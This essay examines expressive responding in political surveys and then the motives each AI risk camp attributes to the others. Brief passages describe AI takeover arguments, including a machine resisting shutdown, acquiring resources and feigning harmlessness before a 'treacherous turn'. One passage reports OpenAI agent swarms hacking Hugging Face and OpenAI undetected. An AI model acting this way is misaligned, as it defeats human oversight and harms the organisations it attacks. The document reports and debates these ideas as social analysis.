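People could honestly mix up the two inaugurations, and those who had never seen the photographs would naturally guess in their own side's favour. The question about the number of people left almost no room for such mistakes. The 2% and 3% who answered it wrongly in the other groups suggest how many people click the wrong box by accident. Subtracting that error rate from the 15% of Trump voters who answered wrongly leaves about 12 or 13% who seem to have given an answer they could see was false. The other 85% gave an answer that embarrassed the new administration. The 15% is probably only a few dozen people,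 since half of the sample was about 700 and only some of them voted for Trump.

Ross and Levy (2023) repeated the study in *Expressive responding in support of Donald Trump*, partly because the original researchers hadn't registered their plan in advance. They questioned 1,018 people in October 2019, when the controversy was more than two years old. Republicans were again more likely than Democrats to choose the wrong photograph, though the effect was smaller. According to Dolan (2024), in *Expressive responding*, a report for PsyPost, strong Republicans were more likely to choose it than those who only leaned Republican, and people who chose it were more likely to say that Obama was the Antichrist. This suggests that the most outlandish answers in political surveys may also be the least sincere.

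These results show that expressive responding happens, but not how common it is on other subjects. Few political claims are as easy to check as the size of a crowd in a photograph. When a claim is harder to check, people have less need to lie, because they can sincerely believe the convenient answer.

### Paying people to be right

On harder questions, researchers can't assume that a wrong answer is insincere. They can pay a random half of the participants for correct answers and see whether Democrats and Republicans disagree less in that half than in the unpaid half. Malka and Adelman review the main studies of this kind.

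Bullock and colleagues (2015) asked about topics such as government spending on debt, and in their first study entered people who answered correctly in a draw for a $200 gift certificate. Prior, Sood and Khanna (2015) asked for economic figures. Peterson and Iyengar (2021) chose questions that the parties were openly fighting over, such as whether millions of people voted illegally in 2016. The studies measured the gap differently, so the table is more useful for comparing the two columns within each study than for comparing gaps between studies.

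| Study | Gap without payment | Gap with payment |
|---|---|---|
| Prior and colleagues, first study | 12.9 | 8.1 |
| Prior and colleagues, second study | 9.9 | 3.8 |
| Prior and colleagues, second study, with a reminder that the president was a Republican | – | No smaller |
| Bullock and colleagues, first study | 11.8 | 5.3 |
| Bullock and colleagues, second study | 14.5 | 5.8 |
| Bullock and colleagues, one question on unemployment under Obama | 36.6 | 23.4 |
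| Peterson and Iyengar, disputed political facts | Mostly 30 to 50 | About a third smaller |
| Peterson and Iyengar, COVID-19 | 0 to 50 | No smaller |

Paying for correct answers narrowed the partisan gap by about half or more in some of the early studies, by a third in the study of disputed facts, and not at all for COVID-19. The subject matter probably explains much of the difference. Few people have any view about spending on debt, so an unpaid participant loses nothing by giving the answer that favors their party. On COVID-19, participants had heard the opposing claims for months, and many had made up their minds. In Peterson and Iyengar's COVID-19 study, the average gap on other disputed subjects, such as climate change, was 32 points. It fell by 9 points when a correct answer was worth 25 cents and by only 6 when it was worth a dollar. If people were hiding what they knew, we would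 expect the larger payment to narrow the gap more.

The size of the gap also depends on how researchers treat "don't know" answers. In the second study by Bullock and colleagues, some participants earned money for answering "don't know", and they gave that answer about half the time. The researchers scored these answers at the average position, halfway between the parties, and the gap fell to 2.8. But without that payment, a participant who had no idea might have sincerely guessed that his own party was right. His switch to "don't know" narrows the gap without showing that his guess would have been a lie.

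In a further analysis, Bullock and colleagues found that payment didn't make people more accurate. If partisans knew the truth and concealed it, payment should have improved their answers. The result fits better with the view that people had little idea of the answer and stopped favouring their own side when doing so cost them money.

### What payment can't show

Participants earn money for the answer the researcher considers correct, which may not be the one they believe. A Republican who thinks the government falsifies its unemployment figures has good reason to give the official figure if he is paid for correct answers, and his own estimate if he isn't. An experimenter would interpret his unpaid answer as a show of party loyalty, although it was what he believed.

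Graham and Yair (2022), in *Expressive Responding and Trump's Big Lie*, avoided this problem by letting people bet on the future. Trump and his allies were predicting that evidence of fraud would keep him in office after his 2020 defeat, and later that it would return him to office in August 2021. Events would settle both predictions whatever the researchers thought. In a November 2020 survey of 1,049 people, nearly all of them Republicans, about 80% of the Republicans who predicted that he would overturn the result appeared sincere when they could bet on it. In a survey of 4,885 people the following July, over 90% of the Republicans who predicted his return to office appeared sincere.

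Graham and Yair asked a further 5,005 people whether Joe Biden had won only because of fraud. They first told one group to ignore their feelings and say what they believed to be true. They gave another group the same instruction and added that they sometimes find people choosing answers they don't really believe. Neither message made a significant difference, and Republicans' average answer moved by no more than 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. They conclude that nearly everyone who endorsed the fraud story meant it, but that only about half were confident, while the rest thought it was probably true. The participants take online surveys for money, so the exact percentages may not hold for Americans in general.

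Matthew Graham used the same method after Trump returned to office, when Republicans became much more cheerful about the economy and Democrats much gloomier. Dolan (2025), in *Expressive responding not to blame for partisan economic views after Trump win*, describes the experiment, which involved more than 2,800 Americans in April and May 2025. They predicted official figures for growth, unemployment and inflation that the government had not yet published, and some could earn $2 for a correct prediction. Those who could earn money spent longer on the questions and looked up more information, but the gap between the parties fell only from 0.44 to 0.38 standard deviations, which could easily have happened by chance.

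In 2026 Graham also published a review of two decades of such research. Across the 44 American studies he reanalysed, attempts to reduce expressive responding narrowed the gap between the parties from about 19% of the scale to about 14%. Payment had the largest effect of the common methods, and appeals for honesty had a much smaller one. Unlike the replication of the photograph study, his review found little sign that strong partisans were more prone to expressive responding than weak ones. According to PoliSciData's summary, he advises that researchers should now run experiments to isolate why people give partisan answers.

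Even a reliable payment effect doesn't identify the people responsible for it. Suppose that 40 out of 100 unpaid Republicans say that unemployment rose, and 30 out of 100 paid ones do. About 10 of the 40 would presumably have answered differently if paid, but nobody in the unpaid group was offered money, so we can't tell which 10. Anyone who called a particular one of the 40 insincere would be wrong about three times out of four.

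It is also unclear whether paid or unpaid survey answers better predict what people will do. Malka and Adelman argue that a partisan who breaks with his party for a dollar in a private survey may be the one engaged in cheap talk, since doing so in public could lose him friends. They cite an experiment by Robbett and Matthews (2018), who paid all participants for correct answers but varied whose answer counted. The gap between the parties was about 5 percentage points when participants decided alone and about 13 points when they voted and earned money only if a majority was right. Caplan's account of voting predicts this difference, which also suggests that unpaid survey answers may resemble the opinions people bring to an election.

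Even people who concede a fact may not change their politics. In one study Malka and Adelman describe, partisans accepted unwelcome economic news and then decided that the president wasn't responsible for the economy. In another, participants correctly read a table that contradicted their views and then dismissed it as not credible.

Behaviour outside the survey can provide a better check, though the results are mixed. In April 2020, Democrats expected more cases of COVID-19 than Republicans did, and payment did not narrow the difference. Mobile phone data showed that people in Republican-voting counties also did less social distancing, even after the researchers allowed for other differences between counties. Those beliefs seem to have been sincere. By contrast, Dolan's 2024 report mentions a study of Florida, where many Trump supporters echoed his attacks on postal voting but kept voting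 by post and misreported how they had voted.

### Jokers and careless respondents

Some false answers have nothing to do with loyalty. In a May 2020 survey by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, about 4% of respondents appeared to have swallowed bleach to treat or prevent COVID-19, which would be around 10 million American adults if taken literally. Litman and colleagues (2023) repeated the survey and added questions to identify people who were joking or not paying attention. Some respondents claimed to have already died of a heart attack, or to be able to name every senator in American history from memory. Levy reports that the researchers removed these people, along with those who said on follow-up that they had swallowed a cleaning product by accident or clicked "yes" by mistake. That left no one who had drunk it deliberately.

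It is especially easy to overstate how common a rare belief is in this way. If 3% of respondents answer at random or for fun, they will hardly affect an estimate of how many people vote, but they can account for the entire estimate of how many drink bleach.

Ross and colleagues (2024), including Levy, used an invented conspiracy theory for the same purpose. They asked people whether the Canadian armed forces were secretly breeding an army of giant, super-intelligent raccoons to invade nearby countries. One hundred and four people endorsed the theory and 940 rejected it. Of those who endorsed it, 68% also said man-made global warming was a hoax, compared with 14% of those who rejected it.

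A small group can distort a poll substantially. About 71 of the raccoon endorsers and 132 of the other participants called global warming a hoax, which is 19% of the whole sample. The endorsers were a tenth of the participants but more than a third of the apparent climate deniers. Removing them lowers the share to 14%, so most of the apparent deniers remain. For stranger claims, such as the theory that 5G phone masts spread the coronavirus, removing the raccoon endorsers left almost nobody who agreed.

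The check filters out unreliable respondents better than it detects lies. It removes people who are joking or who tend to agree with whatever they read, and it might also remove a gullible person who believes in the raccoons. It misses someone who answers every other question truthfully but misreports one belief out of loyalty. The people it catches do little to support Hanson and Simler, since a respondent who claims to have died of a heart attack isn't trying to impress his friends with his loyalty. Some of the strange opinions that critics dismiss as signs of group membership may be jokes.

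### Pizzagate

The Pizzagate conspiracy theory is a harder test. Before the 2016 American presidential election, a story spread that senior Democrats were abusing children at a particular pizzeria in Washington. Millions of Americans told pollsters they believed it. One man went to the pizzeria with a rifle to free the children, and the police arrested him. Nearly all the others who said they believed it did nothing, or did something oddly small, such as leaving the restaurant a bad review online.

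Sommer thinks many of these people could have believed the story and still done nothing, because most of them lived far from the restaurant and trying to rescue somebody from armed criminals would be dangerous. Levy accepts that this explains some of the inaction but not nearly all of it. If the polls were accurate, he argues, several hundred thousand believers lived within easy driving distance, including thousands of gun owners and many police officers, and some of them would surely have organised a rescue. His own theory of deference doesn't explain the inaction either, since the story's implications were obvious.

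Levy's main explanation is that many of them were insincere. He cites Lopez and Hillygus (2018), who flagged 55% of the people who reported believing the story as likely to be insincere. That still leaves many people. If 300,000 apparent believers lived near Washington, removing 55% would leave 135,000.

Levy suggests that some of the rest misread their own minds. Conspiracy theories are entertaining, and a person who imagines he is one of the few to see through the lies may become so absorbed that he mistakes the fantasy for a belief. Levy gives the example of people who offered, as evidence that the COVID-19 pandemic was planned, the fact that "delta omicron" is an anagram of "media control". He finds it hard to believe that anyone who cites this is even trying to get the facts right. But some people who have since rejected such theories say they were sincere at the time. Levy believes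 they were mistaken about themselves, which makes his explanation hard to test because he can set aside the testimony that would count against it.

Mercier thinks that people kept the story separate from the common-sense beliefs they use to decide what to do. He thinks they weren't lying, but used the story mainly for the pleasure and company they got from sharing it. Van Leeuwen's theory gives a similar result, since a symbolic credence shouldn't lead anyone to take a gun to Washington. Simler would also expect people to ignore a crony belief when acting on it would be dangerous. All three accounts explain why most people who endorsed the story stayed at home, so their inaction isn't evidence for one account over the others.

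Inaction is also weaker evidence against sincere belief than Levy suggests. To judge how strange it was, we would need to know how often people intervene when they sincerely believe that strangers are committing a terrible crime and the authorities are ignoring it, and Levy gives no figure for this. Few people who believe that a distant government tortures prisoners would respond by leaving a bad review, but most of them also do nothing about it.

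Westra's account suggests a further test, based on how endorsers treated one another. If most of them sincerely believed the story, they should have been puzzled or appalled that their friends stayed at home. If they were joking, they shouldn't have minded much when someone admitted it was nonsense. If the story was a symbolic belief, they should have forgiven a friend for doing nothing but not for saying that the children didn't exist.

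## The AI risk camps and what each says about the others' motives

Most people who argue about AI in public do so under their own names and for years, so few of them can be joking or clicking at random. But they have accused one another of being motivated by group loyalty, vanity, prejudice and greed.

### Three camps

The people whom opponents call doomers think AI poses a substantial existential risk, and most of them call their field AI safety. The mathematician Olle Häggström outlines their argument in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (2024). It is possible, and may soon be practical, to build a machine vastly better than humans at whatever it takes to gain power. Such a machine could have almost any goal, because an intelligent machine need not have good values. Whatever its goal, it would be more likely to reach it if nobody switched it off and it had more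 resources. Unless its makers give it values very close to ours, it may therefore come into conflict with us and win. Häggström doesn't claim to have proved this, but he thinks we would be foolish to ignore it.

Michel Justen's *A guide to the AI tribes* traces the camp back to the Extropians, a mailing list for technology enthusiasts that a teenage Yudkowsky found in the mid-1990s. In 1998 Yudkowsky wanted humanity to reach superhuman AI as fast as possible. By 2001 he was trying to work out how to make such an AI friendly, and he never found an answer that satisfied him. LessWrong grew out of this circle. A second network formed around effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reason to do as much good as possible and initially focused on global poverty. Its main funder, Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, has given more than $530 million to work on the risks of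 advanced AI since 2016. Most of the money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. After the success of ChatGPT, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and other eminent AI scientists from outside both networks joined the camp.

Accelerationists think that AI will bring cures, wealth and freedom from dangerous work, so every delay means more deaths. They also expect regulation to protect large companies from small ones and to give governments control over what people can say. The best-known movement, effective accelerationism or "e/acc", began on Twitter, now X, in late 2022 and is still mainly online there. The physicist Guillaume Verdon, posting anonymously as BasedBeffJezos, argued that the universe tends towards civilisations that capture more and more energy, and that people should help this happen. The investors Marc Andreessen and Garry Tan spread versions that rely less on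 claims about the universe. Andreessen, his business partner Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, founded Leading the Future, a political action committee that backs candidates who favour AI and campaigns against those who want to regulate it.

AI ethicists study harms that AI is already causing, such as biased face recognition and hiring software, mass surveillance and the abuse of low-paid workers. Justen says the field took shape in the mid-2010s, helped by research in 2016 that revealed racial bias in face recognition and in tools used for prison sentencing. Its best-known member is Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's ethical AI team until 2020, when she lost her job in a dispute over a paper on the faults of large language models. She now runs a research institute called DAIR. Ethicists meet at academic conferences such as FAccT (Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency).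 They sometimes attend the same conferences as safety researchers. For *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) recruited researchers from both camps at a conference held by the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI.

### People who do not fit

Texas Public Radio's September 2026 guide for general readers, *The AI safety debate is confusing*, separates "safetyists", who do research and call for regulation, from the effective altruists who fund them. It adds a populist right, whose spokesmen Steve Bannon and Tucker Carlson worry about jobs, children, religion and the power of technology companies. That month Bannon shared a platform with the socialist senator Bernie Sanders. Sanders wanted an immediate pause, a permanent ban on superintelligence and a treaty with China. Bannon wanted slower development and a national regulator, but also wanted to cut China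 off from American AI. People can therefore want to slow AI development without sharing the doomers' reasons or one another's.

Others hold that AI is a "normal technology", powerful but comparable to electricity or the internet. Justen doesn't count them as a tribe, because nobody holds conferences or spends millions to promote the idea. Without an organized group behind it, the view can hardly signal membership in one, though it may still help people who hold it look level-headed.

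A guide by the news agency AFP, published in the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard, contrasts doomers with accelerationists and puts most big technology companies in a cautious middle. It leaves out the ethicists. It treats the AI scientist Yann LeCun as a separate case because he has spent years dismissing warnings of existential danger. Häggström classes him as an accelerationist. AFP describes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as the doomers' chief representative inside the industry. Many in Yudkowsky's circle think Anthropic is hypocritical for warning about a technology it is helping to build.

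Opponents assign most of the labels in the AI risk debate. Texas Public Radio says that rivals use "AI Doomers" derisively for effective altruists, although AFP uses "doomers" as an ordinary description. In a 2023 essay, Andreessen stretched the word to cover people who worry about hate speech or unemployment, and he listed "AI ethicist" among the professions "paid to be doomers". So the word can't itself be a badge, which people choose to wear. "e/acc" is much closer to one, since supporters put it after their names on X.

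### Andreessen's charge against the doomers

Andreessen's essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, published on the website of his venture capital firm, a16z, is the best-known attempt to explain fear of AI by the motives of the people who express it. Andreessen says that impugning people's motives isn't enough, so he first argues that the people he criticizes are wrong. He writes that AI is code that people own and control, and that it has no goals because it isn't alive. He also asks what observation would refute the doomers' hypothesis and says that they mostly don't answer. He then offers three explanations for their belief.

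Andreessen's first explanation concerns people who build AI and also warn about it. He thinks they are advertising the importance of their work, which Simler would call showing off. He cites what John von Neumann said when Robert Oppenheimer agonised over the atomic bomb, that some people confess guilt to claim credit for the sin. His second explanation is that many doomers earn their living by being doomers. The third is that "AI risk" has become a cult in the San Francisco Bay Area, with a coming apocalypse, a devout minority that can avert it and a purified world afterwards.

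Vanity better explains warnings about AI from people who keep building it than from people who leave. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". He may have gained admirers, but he gave up the work he was supposedly trying to make look important.

The comparison with a cult rests on resemblance, but accelerationism shows some of the same features, so the resemblance can't explain why the two sides disagree. Andreessen himself calls AI perhaps the best thing our civilisation has ever created and its development a moral obligation to our children. Émile Torres, a philosopher whose work with Gebru is discussed below, also compares these ideas to a secular religion, but includes the accelerationists among its followers.

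A better case that concern about AI works as a badge depends less on apocalypse than on how people live. Someone who moves to Berkeley to work on AI safety may find that her employer, her housemates and most of her friends share one view of the risk. They also share a vocabulary. A "treacherous turn" is the moment when an AI stops pretending to be harmless, and a "paperclip maximiser" is an AI that destroys us in pursuit of a trivial goal. If she changed her mind, she might lose her job and much of her social life at once. The rewards can also reach people who haven't moved there yet. Clarke's *Why E/Acc Feels Psychopathic* describes PLZDONTKILLUS, a free month-long residency for people who want to make videos about the dangers of AI. Andreessen responded by calling the leaders of AI doomerism a "Berkeley lifestyle grift" and saying that its young followers believe the propaganda and ruin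 their lives.

The doomers can reply that their community didn't exist when its founders formed their views. Yudkowsky began to worry while on a mailing list of techno-optimists. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, published a sharp criticism of Yudkowsky's institute in 2012 and changed his mind over the next few years. Hinton and Bengio had made their reputations before they raised the alarm. Outside the community, people who voiced concern about AI could suffer for it. A person quoted in *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023) said that anyone who raised it risked being "mocked and treated like a crazy person" and damaging their job prospects.

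These replies show that social reward can't be the whole explanation, and that it explains the founders' views least well. They are much weaker evidence about recruits who joined after the money and friendships were in place.

The Dossier, a newsletter that calls the doomers a cult and accuses them of wanting to control AI themselves, still says most of them are sincere. On Simler's account, their sincerity hardly weakens the charge that they hold crony beliefs, because he expects people to sincerely believe what their friends reward. It does count against the simpler accusation that they are frauds.

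### Does LessWrong reward concern about AI?

Simler praised LessWrong for judging its members on accuracy. The forum has also been the main place where people discuss concerns about AI, so its members might be rewarding each other for agreeing that AI is dangerous and calling that accuracy.

Justen's testimony supports this suspicion. He reports that *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky's list of reasons why advanced AI will kill everyone, is among the most upvoted posts in the forum's history. He says all the tribes, including AI safety, have developed echo chambers, hero worship and ways of signalling status to fellow members. His employer receives money from Coefficient Giving, so he had some reason to criticize the AI safety tribe less harshly.

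Häggström gives a more specific example of social pressure. He says that until 2022 or so, AI safety researchers more or less avoided talking about slowing AI down, for fear that people would take them for Luddites, although anyone who thought extinction likely had an obvious reason to consider a slowdown. This suggests that they cared about their standing. But they were trying to please technologists, and the pressure made them sound less alarmed than they might have otherwise.

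Members of the forum have, however, given critics a hearing. *What are reasonable AI fears* (2023) linked to an essay by Hanson arguing that most fear of AI is overblown. One commenter identified the central disagreement as whether companies can choose the values of the AIs they make, and agreed with Yudkowsky that they can't. Another replied that companies had visibly chosen ChatGPT's values, and that ChatGPT was unlikely to be merely deceiving them. A group that punished dissent would not leave that exchange in public view. People can also read the forum without joining the camp. Greg Brockman reportedly ran a LessWrong reading group before he helped found OpenAI, and he now helps fund the campaign against regulation.

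Readers may have upvoted *AGI Ruin* because it said what their friends say or because they thought its arguments were good. The upvotes don't show which, because a forum that rewarded only accuracy would also have upvoted a warning its members found convincing. Simler's remedy works least well on questions that nobody can check, and nobody can yet check whether advanced AI will kill everyone.

### Hanson on fear of AI

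In *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (Quillette, 2023), Hanson attributes the doomers' fear mainly to "othering" AIs, or treating them as a dangerously different group, rather than to social display. He blames othering partly on prejudice against the idea of a metal mind, and partly on a fear of change that grows because we know so little about future AIs. He does see a social side to it, since people other AIs to present a united front against an enemy.

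He does think it's worth preparing for a sudden change in which machines take most jobs, leaving everyone who doesn't own AI, or the land, energy and hardware it uses, without an income. He suggests insurance that would pay out from a worldwide portfolio of such assets. But he doesn't think AIs are especially likely to rise up and kill us. He expects competing firms to make and test them, and to pay for most of their mistakes. He argues that fear of punishment and disapproval, more than goodness, keeps humans from stealing or revolting more often, and that the same threats can restrain AIs.

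In *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear Of Future*, an Overcoming Bias post from the same period, Hanson says that in four decades among futurists he has found people vaguely optimistic about the future until someone describes it in detail. Then they become deeply uncomfortable, and most recover by telling themselves that it is only science fiction, which ChatGPT made harder to do. Hanson argues that our descendants would have had alien values even without AI, because human cultures change about as fast as technology and the economy, and he expects both to change more than fifty times faster within a century or so. He concludes that people who fear AIs with unfamiliar values should also fear their great-grandchildren. Most of those who answered him online said they feared AIs far more, because humans would still share more of their values, but he thought they could explain little about why.

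One reader of the post objected that he and his friends generally welcome new technology, and that they fear superhuman AI because humans have wiped out many less intelligent species. Justen supports him, saying that the typical AI safety advocate is still pro-technology and enjoys riding in a self-driving taxi, while the people who most despise AI products tend to be on the ethicists' side. This is one observer's impression, but a general fear of change should make people dislike the taxi too. Hanson's explanation seems to fit the wider public better, and his evidence came from them.

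The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Does AI risk “other” the AIs?*, wrote the most careful reply. He reconstructs Hanson's argument in three steps:

1. People fear future AIs more than future humans because they think that AIs are more likely to kill us or seize power, and more likely to fill the future with things of no value.
2. AIs are not in fact more likely to do either.
3. So the extra fear is only favouritism towards our own group.

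Carlsmith points out that hardly anyone in Yudkowsky's circle objects to minds made of silicon, and that most would care about an AI that could suffer. He also argues that some differences do justify fear. If Bob, unlike you, likes to murder people, you are right to worry when he gains power. Hanson's argument therefore depends on its second step, which Carlsmith thinks he defends too quickly. Training AIs to fit into human jobs may not give them human values, and laws may not restrain AIs that hold most of the physical power.

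Carlsmith takes the comparison with our descendants more seriously. But he says that if future humans really would build a world that we would find worthless even after careful thought, we have reason to influence their values too, and it doesn't follow that we should worry less about AIs. He is uneasy about that much control over other people's minds, and he credits Hanson with noticing the problem.

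A commenter defended Hanson on a point that Carlsmith had passed over. The commenter argued that clever people have little in common beyond being clever, so they don't band together against everyone else, and AIs may not band together against humans either. An AI that tried to organise a revolt would also risk exposure each time it approached a new recruit. Later events make this argument less reassuring. Texas Public Radio's guide reports that swarms of OpenAI's agents worked together to hack the software platform Hugging Face, and OpenAI itself, without alerting any human. The agents all came from one company, so the incident shows little about whether rival AIs would cooperate, but it shows that AIs can coordinate without being noticed. That also counts against Hanson's confidence that AI makers will monitor their systems closely.

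Hanson's and Andreessen's explanations share a weakness, because a reader who thinks AI really may kill us doesn't particularly need prejudice, vanity or a cult to explain why other people think so too.

### Provocation among accelerationists

Members of the e/acc movement announce their allegiance in their usernames and often say things that most people find repellent. Verdon described himself as "post-humanist" and wrote that consciousness will have to move out of biological bodies to spread to the stars. He called the makers of videos about AI risk "psyop factories" and said their work was evil. Such talk looks like a signal of loyalty, since it makes a person less welcome elsewhere. But Verdon was anonymous when he started, so his early posts can't have hurt him much. Supporters who added the label to their real names risked more, though perhaps not much in Silicon Valley, where many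 investors agreed with them.

Clarke would join the accelerationists over the doomers "every time", but he thinks they come across as a little psychopathic. Gunpowder, railways and nuclear weapons all led to many deaths, and he expects AI to do the same even if every promise made for it comes true. People who cheer for AI without mentioning the dead seem to accept those deaths. This is a poor way to persuade the public, which is some evidence that they write their posts for other accelerationists.

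The movement's history also suggests that people used the label to show which group they belonged to. Justen reports that fewer people call themselves e/acc than at its peak in 2024, and that its spirit passed into the "Tech Right" as Silicon Valley moved towards Donald Trump. The opinions about regulation outlasted the label, but that doesn't show whether people held them sincerely. A sincere libertarian might well drop the name and keep his views, and someone who held the views to please his friends would also have kept them, because he still had the same friends.

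Accelerationists joke a lot, but they also have a substantive argument. If AI could cure diseases, delaying it will let people die whom it would have saved. Anyone who believes this has a good reason to say it loudly and often, as does anyone who believes that AI may kill us all. People who hold a belief because they trust its source have little reason to advertise it, but people who want to change government policy do. Public display is therefore weaker evidence that a belief is held to signal group membership among campaigners than among people who merely have an opinion.

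### Ethicists, safety researchers and TESCREAL

Ethicists and safety researchers both want companies to be more careful, but they quarrel, mainly because they compete for attention and money, according to Häggström. Critics complain that AI safety draws attention away from other problems, and the ethicist Meredith Whittaker has called existential risk a ghost story. Häggström concluded that calls for the other side to be quiet come overwhelmingly from the ethicists, though he had expected to find them on both sides.

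Häggström also doubts that AI ethicists are losing anything. A study of the months after spring 2023, when extinction was in the headlines, found that attention to AI ethics and funding for it rose substantially. In an experiment, people who had first read about AI safety became more willing to support work on ethicists' concerns. He calls neither result conclusive, since many other things were happening in 2023.

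He then speculates about why some ethicists dismiss the risk. Some open their talks with a joke about the *Terminator* films, and he suspects that repeating it has convinced them that the subject is silly. Others, he suggests, see every problem as a conflict between privileged and marginalised groups, and a disaster that kills everybody equally doesn't fit that view. He adds that his own side may have put them off by talking about people who will live millions of years from now. He suspects these causes because these ethicists rarely explain why they think the risk is negligible, and explain it badly when they do. He says that his own sympathies are with AI safety and that this is the most speculative part of his essay.

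*Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* gives the ethicists' side of the same quarrel. They spent years warning about biased algorithms, and some lost their jobs for it, often at companies that now invest heavily in AI safety. Safety researchers dismissed their concerns as dumb or as mere arguments about status, and some gloated when newspapers began covering extinction risk. Ethicists say they doubt the other side's case because it rarely describes how an AI would kill us, relies on a poor analogy with nuclear weapons and states guesses as certainties. They also think members of an elite worry about extinction because it is the only harm from AI likely to reach them.

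Part of the hostility may come from manners. Safety researchers who attended ethics conferences asked people bluntly why they dismissed the risk of uncontrollable AI. Such questions may be ordinary among safety researchers, but the ethicists felt interrogated. A deeper cause is that the two groups disagree widely about how likely AI is to escape human control. Someone who thinks the chance is negligible will find it hard to believe that an intelligent person who talks about little else is acting in good faith. Each side may therefore suspect the other's motives even if both are sincere.

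The ethicists' most ambitious explanation of their opponents is TESCREAL, a word Torres and Gebru coined from the initials of transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Between them, these movements and doctrines favour enhancing human beings, settling space, creating superhuman intelligence, reasoning better and protecting the distant future. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* uses the theory to explain how artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system that can do almost anything a person can, became the industry's goal. Gebru and Torres argue that the values behind much of this goal come from the Anglo-American eugenics movement of the twentieth century. They say that its prejudices survive among people building AGI, and that these people harm marginalised groups and use the language of "safety" to avoid accountability.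 They want researchers to give up on all-purpose systems and build systems for defined tasks, which people can test.

This puts Yudkowsky and Andreessen on the same side. Torres concedes that some safety researchers now want a slowdown, but thinks they will join the race once they believe they can control the result. Ozy Brennan, in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, agrees that the two men share assumptions, such as that the human mind isn't unique and that our descendants should spread through space. In the same way, a medieval peasant would notice how much Republicans and Democrats have in common. Justen's history also supports this, since Yudkowsky, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and a co-founder of DeepMind all wrote for the Extropian list.

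Brennan objects that people don't hold these beliefs as a bundle. Many effective altruists worry about AI without wanting to become immortal or live among the stars. Torres also treats strange thought experiments as if they were plans, although hardly anyone has acted on them. In Brennan's view, the real disagreement is about facts. Whether people put AI ahead of climate change depends on whether they think it may kill us within 30 years, whatever their philosophy.

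The word works well as a boundary marker because few people apply it to themselves, members of one camp use it far more than outsiders do, and it gives those members a reason to distrust someone before hearing his argument. Häggström complains that Gebru and Torres quoted Hinton as saying that superhuman AI is a more serious threat than bias, but cut the end of his sentence, where he says that bias needs urgent attention now. The missing words would have made the division between the camps less clear. However, every academic field has terms that only its members use, and a claim about intellectual ancestry can be right or wrong like any other historical claim. Bo and colleagues cite critics who make the more modest complaint that the AI safety community's ties to effective altruism and rationalism made it too homogeneous and excluded outsiders.

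The quarrel is also only part of what ethicists do. According to TIME, DAIR has worked on both the ideology behind AGI and the poorly paid workers the industry depends on. Evidence of how a company treats those workers doesn't depend on the TESCREAL argument or on the existence of AI safety as a field.

### Money

Each camp accuses another of having financial motives. Andreessen says that doomers are paid to be doomers, and critics say that his optimism follows his investments. Disconnect, a blog critical of the technology industry, remarked that his firm had been one of the biggest promoters of cryptocurrency and turned to AI when the story around it collapsed. Jensen Huang, who argues for light regulation, runs Nvidia, which sells chips to most of the AI industry.

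The doomer camp has financial ties to AI companies. Moskovitz, who pays for much AI safety research, was an early investor in Anthropic. His stake, now worth more than $500 million, reportedly went into a separate non-profit vehicle in early 2025. Karnofsky is married to one of Anthropic's founders and now works there. *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* notes that talk of extinction makes a company's product sound powerful, which attracts investors and recruits, and may help the company obtain rules that suit it. Schneier on Security's *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power* warns that established companies can better afford to comply with expensive regulation than new ones.

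Financial interests bias people by a different route from social reward. For example, a foundation might pay Priya to write reports on extinction risk while she lives in a town where nobody else has heard of it. Tom, a programmer, might earn nothing from his opinion but have friends who are all afraid of AI. If they changed their minds, Priya would lose her grant and Tom would lose his friends. Priya can name her funder at the top of each report, as Justen does in his guide, so that readers can allow for it. Tom has no equivalent notice to put on his opinions, and it wouldn't occur to him that he needed one.

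Payment may also leave everybody's opinion unchanged. If a foundation hires only people who already fear AI, and a venture capital firm hires only people who don't, both will have sincere staff. So a critic who shows that someone is paid for a position hasn't shown that the payment produced it. The public will still hear more from the side with more money.

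## How to tell whether a position is held for social reward

The camps in the AI risk debate mostly infer one another's motives from salaries, friendships and tone of voice. Simler and Hanson each listed signs that a belief benefits its holder socially, and both asked readers to check their own beliefs.

### Two lists of warning signs

In *Crony Beliefs*, Simler names six signs of a crony belief, the most important of which is strong emotion. Someone who is sincerely alarmed about AI could easily show all six.

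| Simler's sign | Why social reward would produce it | Why sincere alarm about AI would too |
|---|---|---|
| The belief is abstract and impractical | People have no selfish reason to correct a belief they can't use | Hardly anyone can protect himself from a superintelligent machine |
| It gets the benefit of the doubt | People go easy on a belief they want to hold | Someone who trusts the experts assumes they can answer an objection |
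| It is conspicuous | Friends can reward only what they know about | Someone who thinks everybody may die wants to warn them |
| Its holder is overconfident | A wavering member earns less trust | Hedged warnings get little attention |
| Its holder won't bet on it | Part of him suspects that it is false | He couldn't enjoy his winnings |
| It arouses pride, anguish or anger | The belief needs protection from criticism | He is frightened, and angry with people he thinks are risking his children's lives |

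A sign is useful only if people who hold a belief for social reward show it more often than other believers do. Suppose 100 people post online that AI may kill everyone. Thirty believe it mainly for social reward, and 70 because of arguments or sources they trust. Of the 30, 80% talk about it constantly and get upset when anyone disagrees. Of the 70, 60% do the same, because they are afraid. That makes 24 loud, upset people who believe for social reward and 42 who believe for the other reasons. If we meet one of these 66, the chance that he believes for social reward is 24 ÷ 66, or 36%, up from 30% before we noticed how he behaved.

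The likelihood ratio is only 1.33 (80% ÷ 60%). It would be much higher for a subject that sincere people have little reason to get upset about. If the 100 people were arguing about whether a dead painter was overrated, perhaps only 10% of the 70 sincere ones would get upset. The ratio would then be 8, and the chance that an upset person holds the position for social reward would rise to 24 ÷ 31, or 77%.

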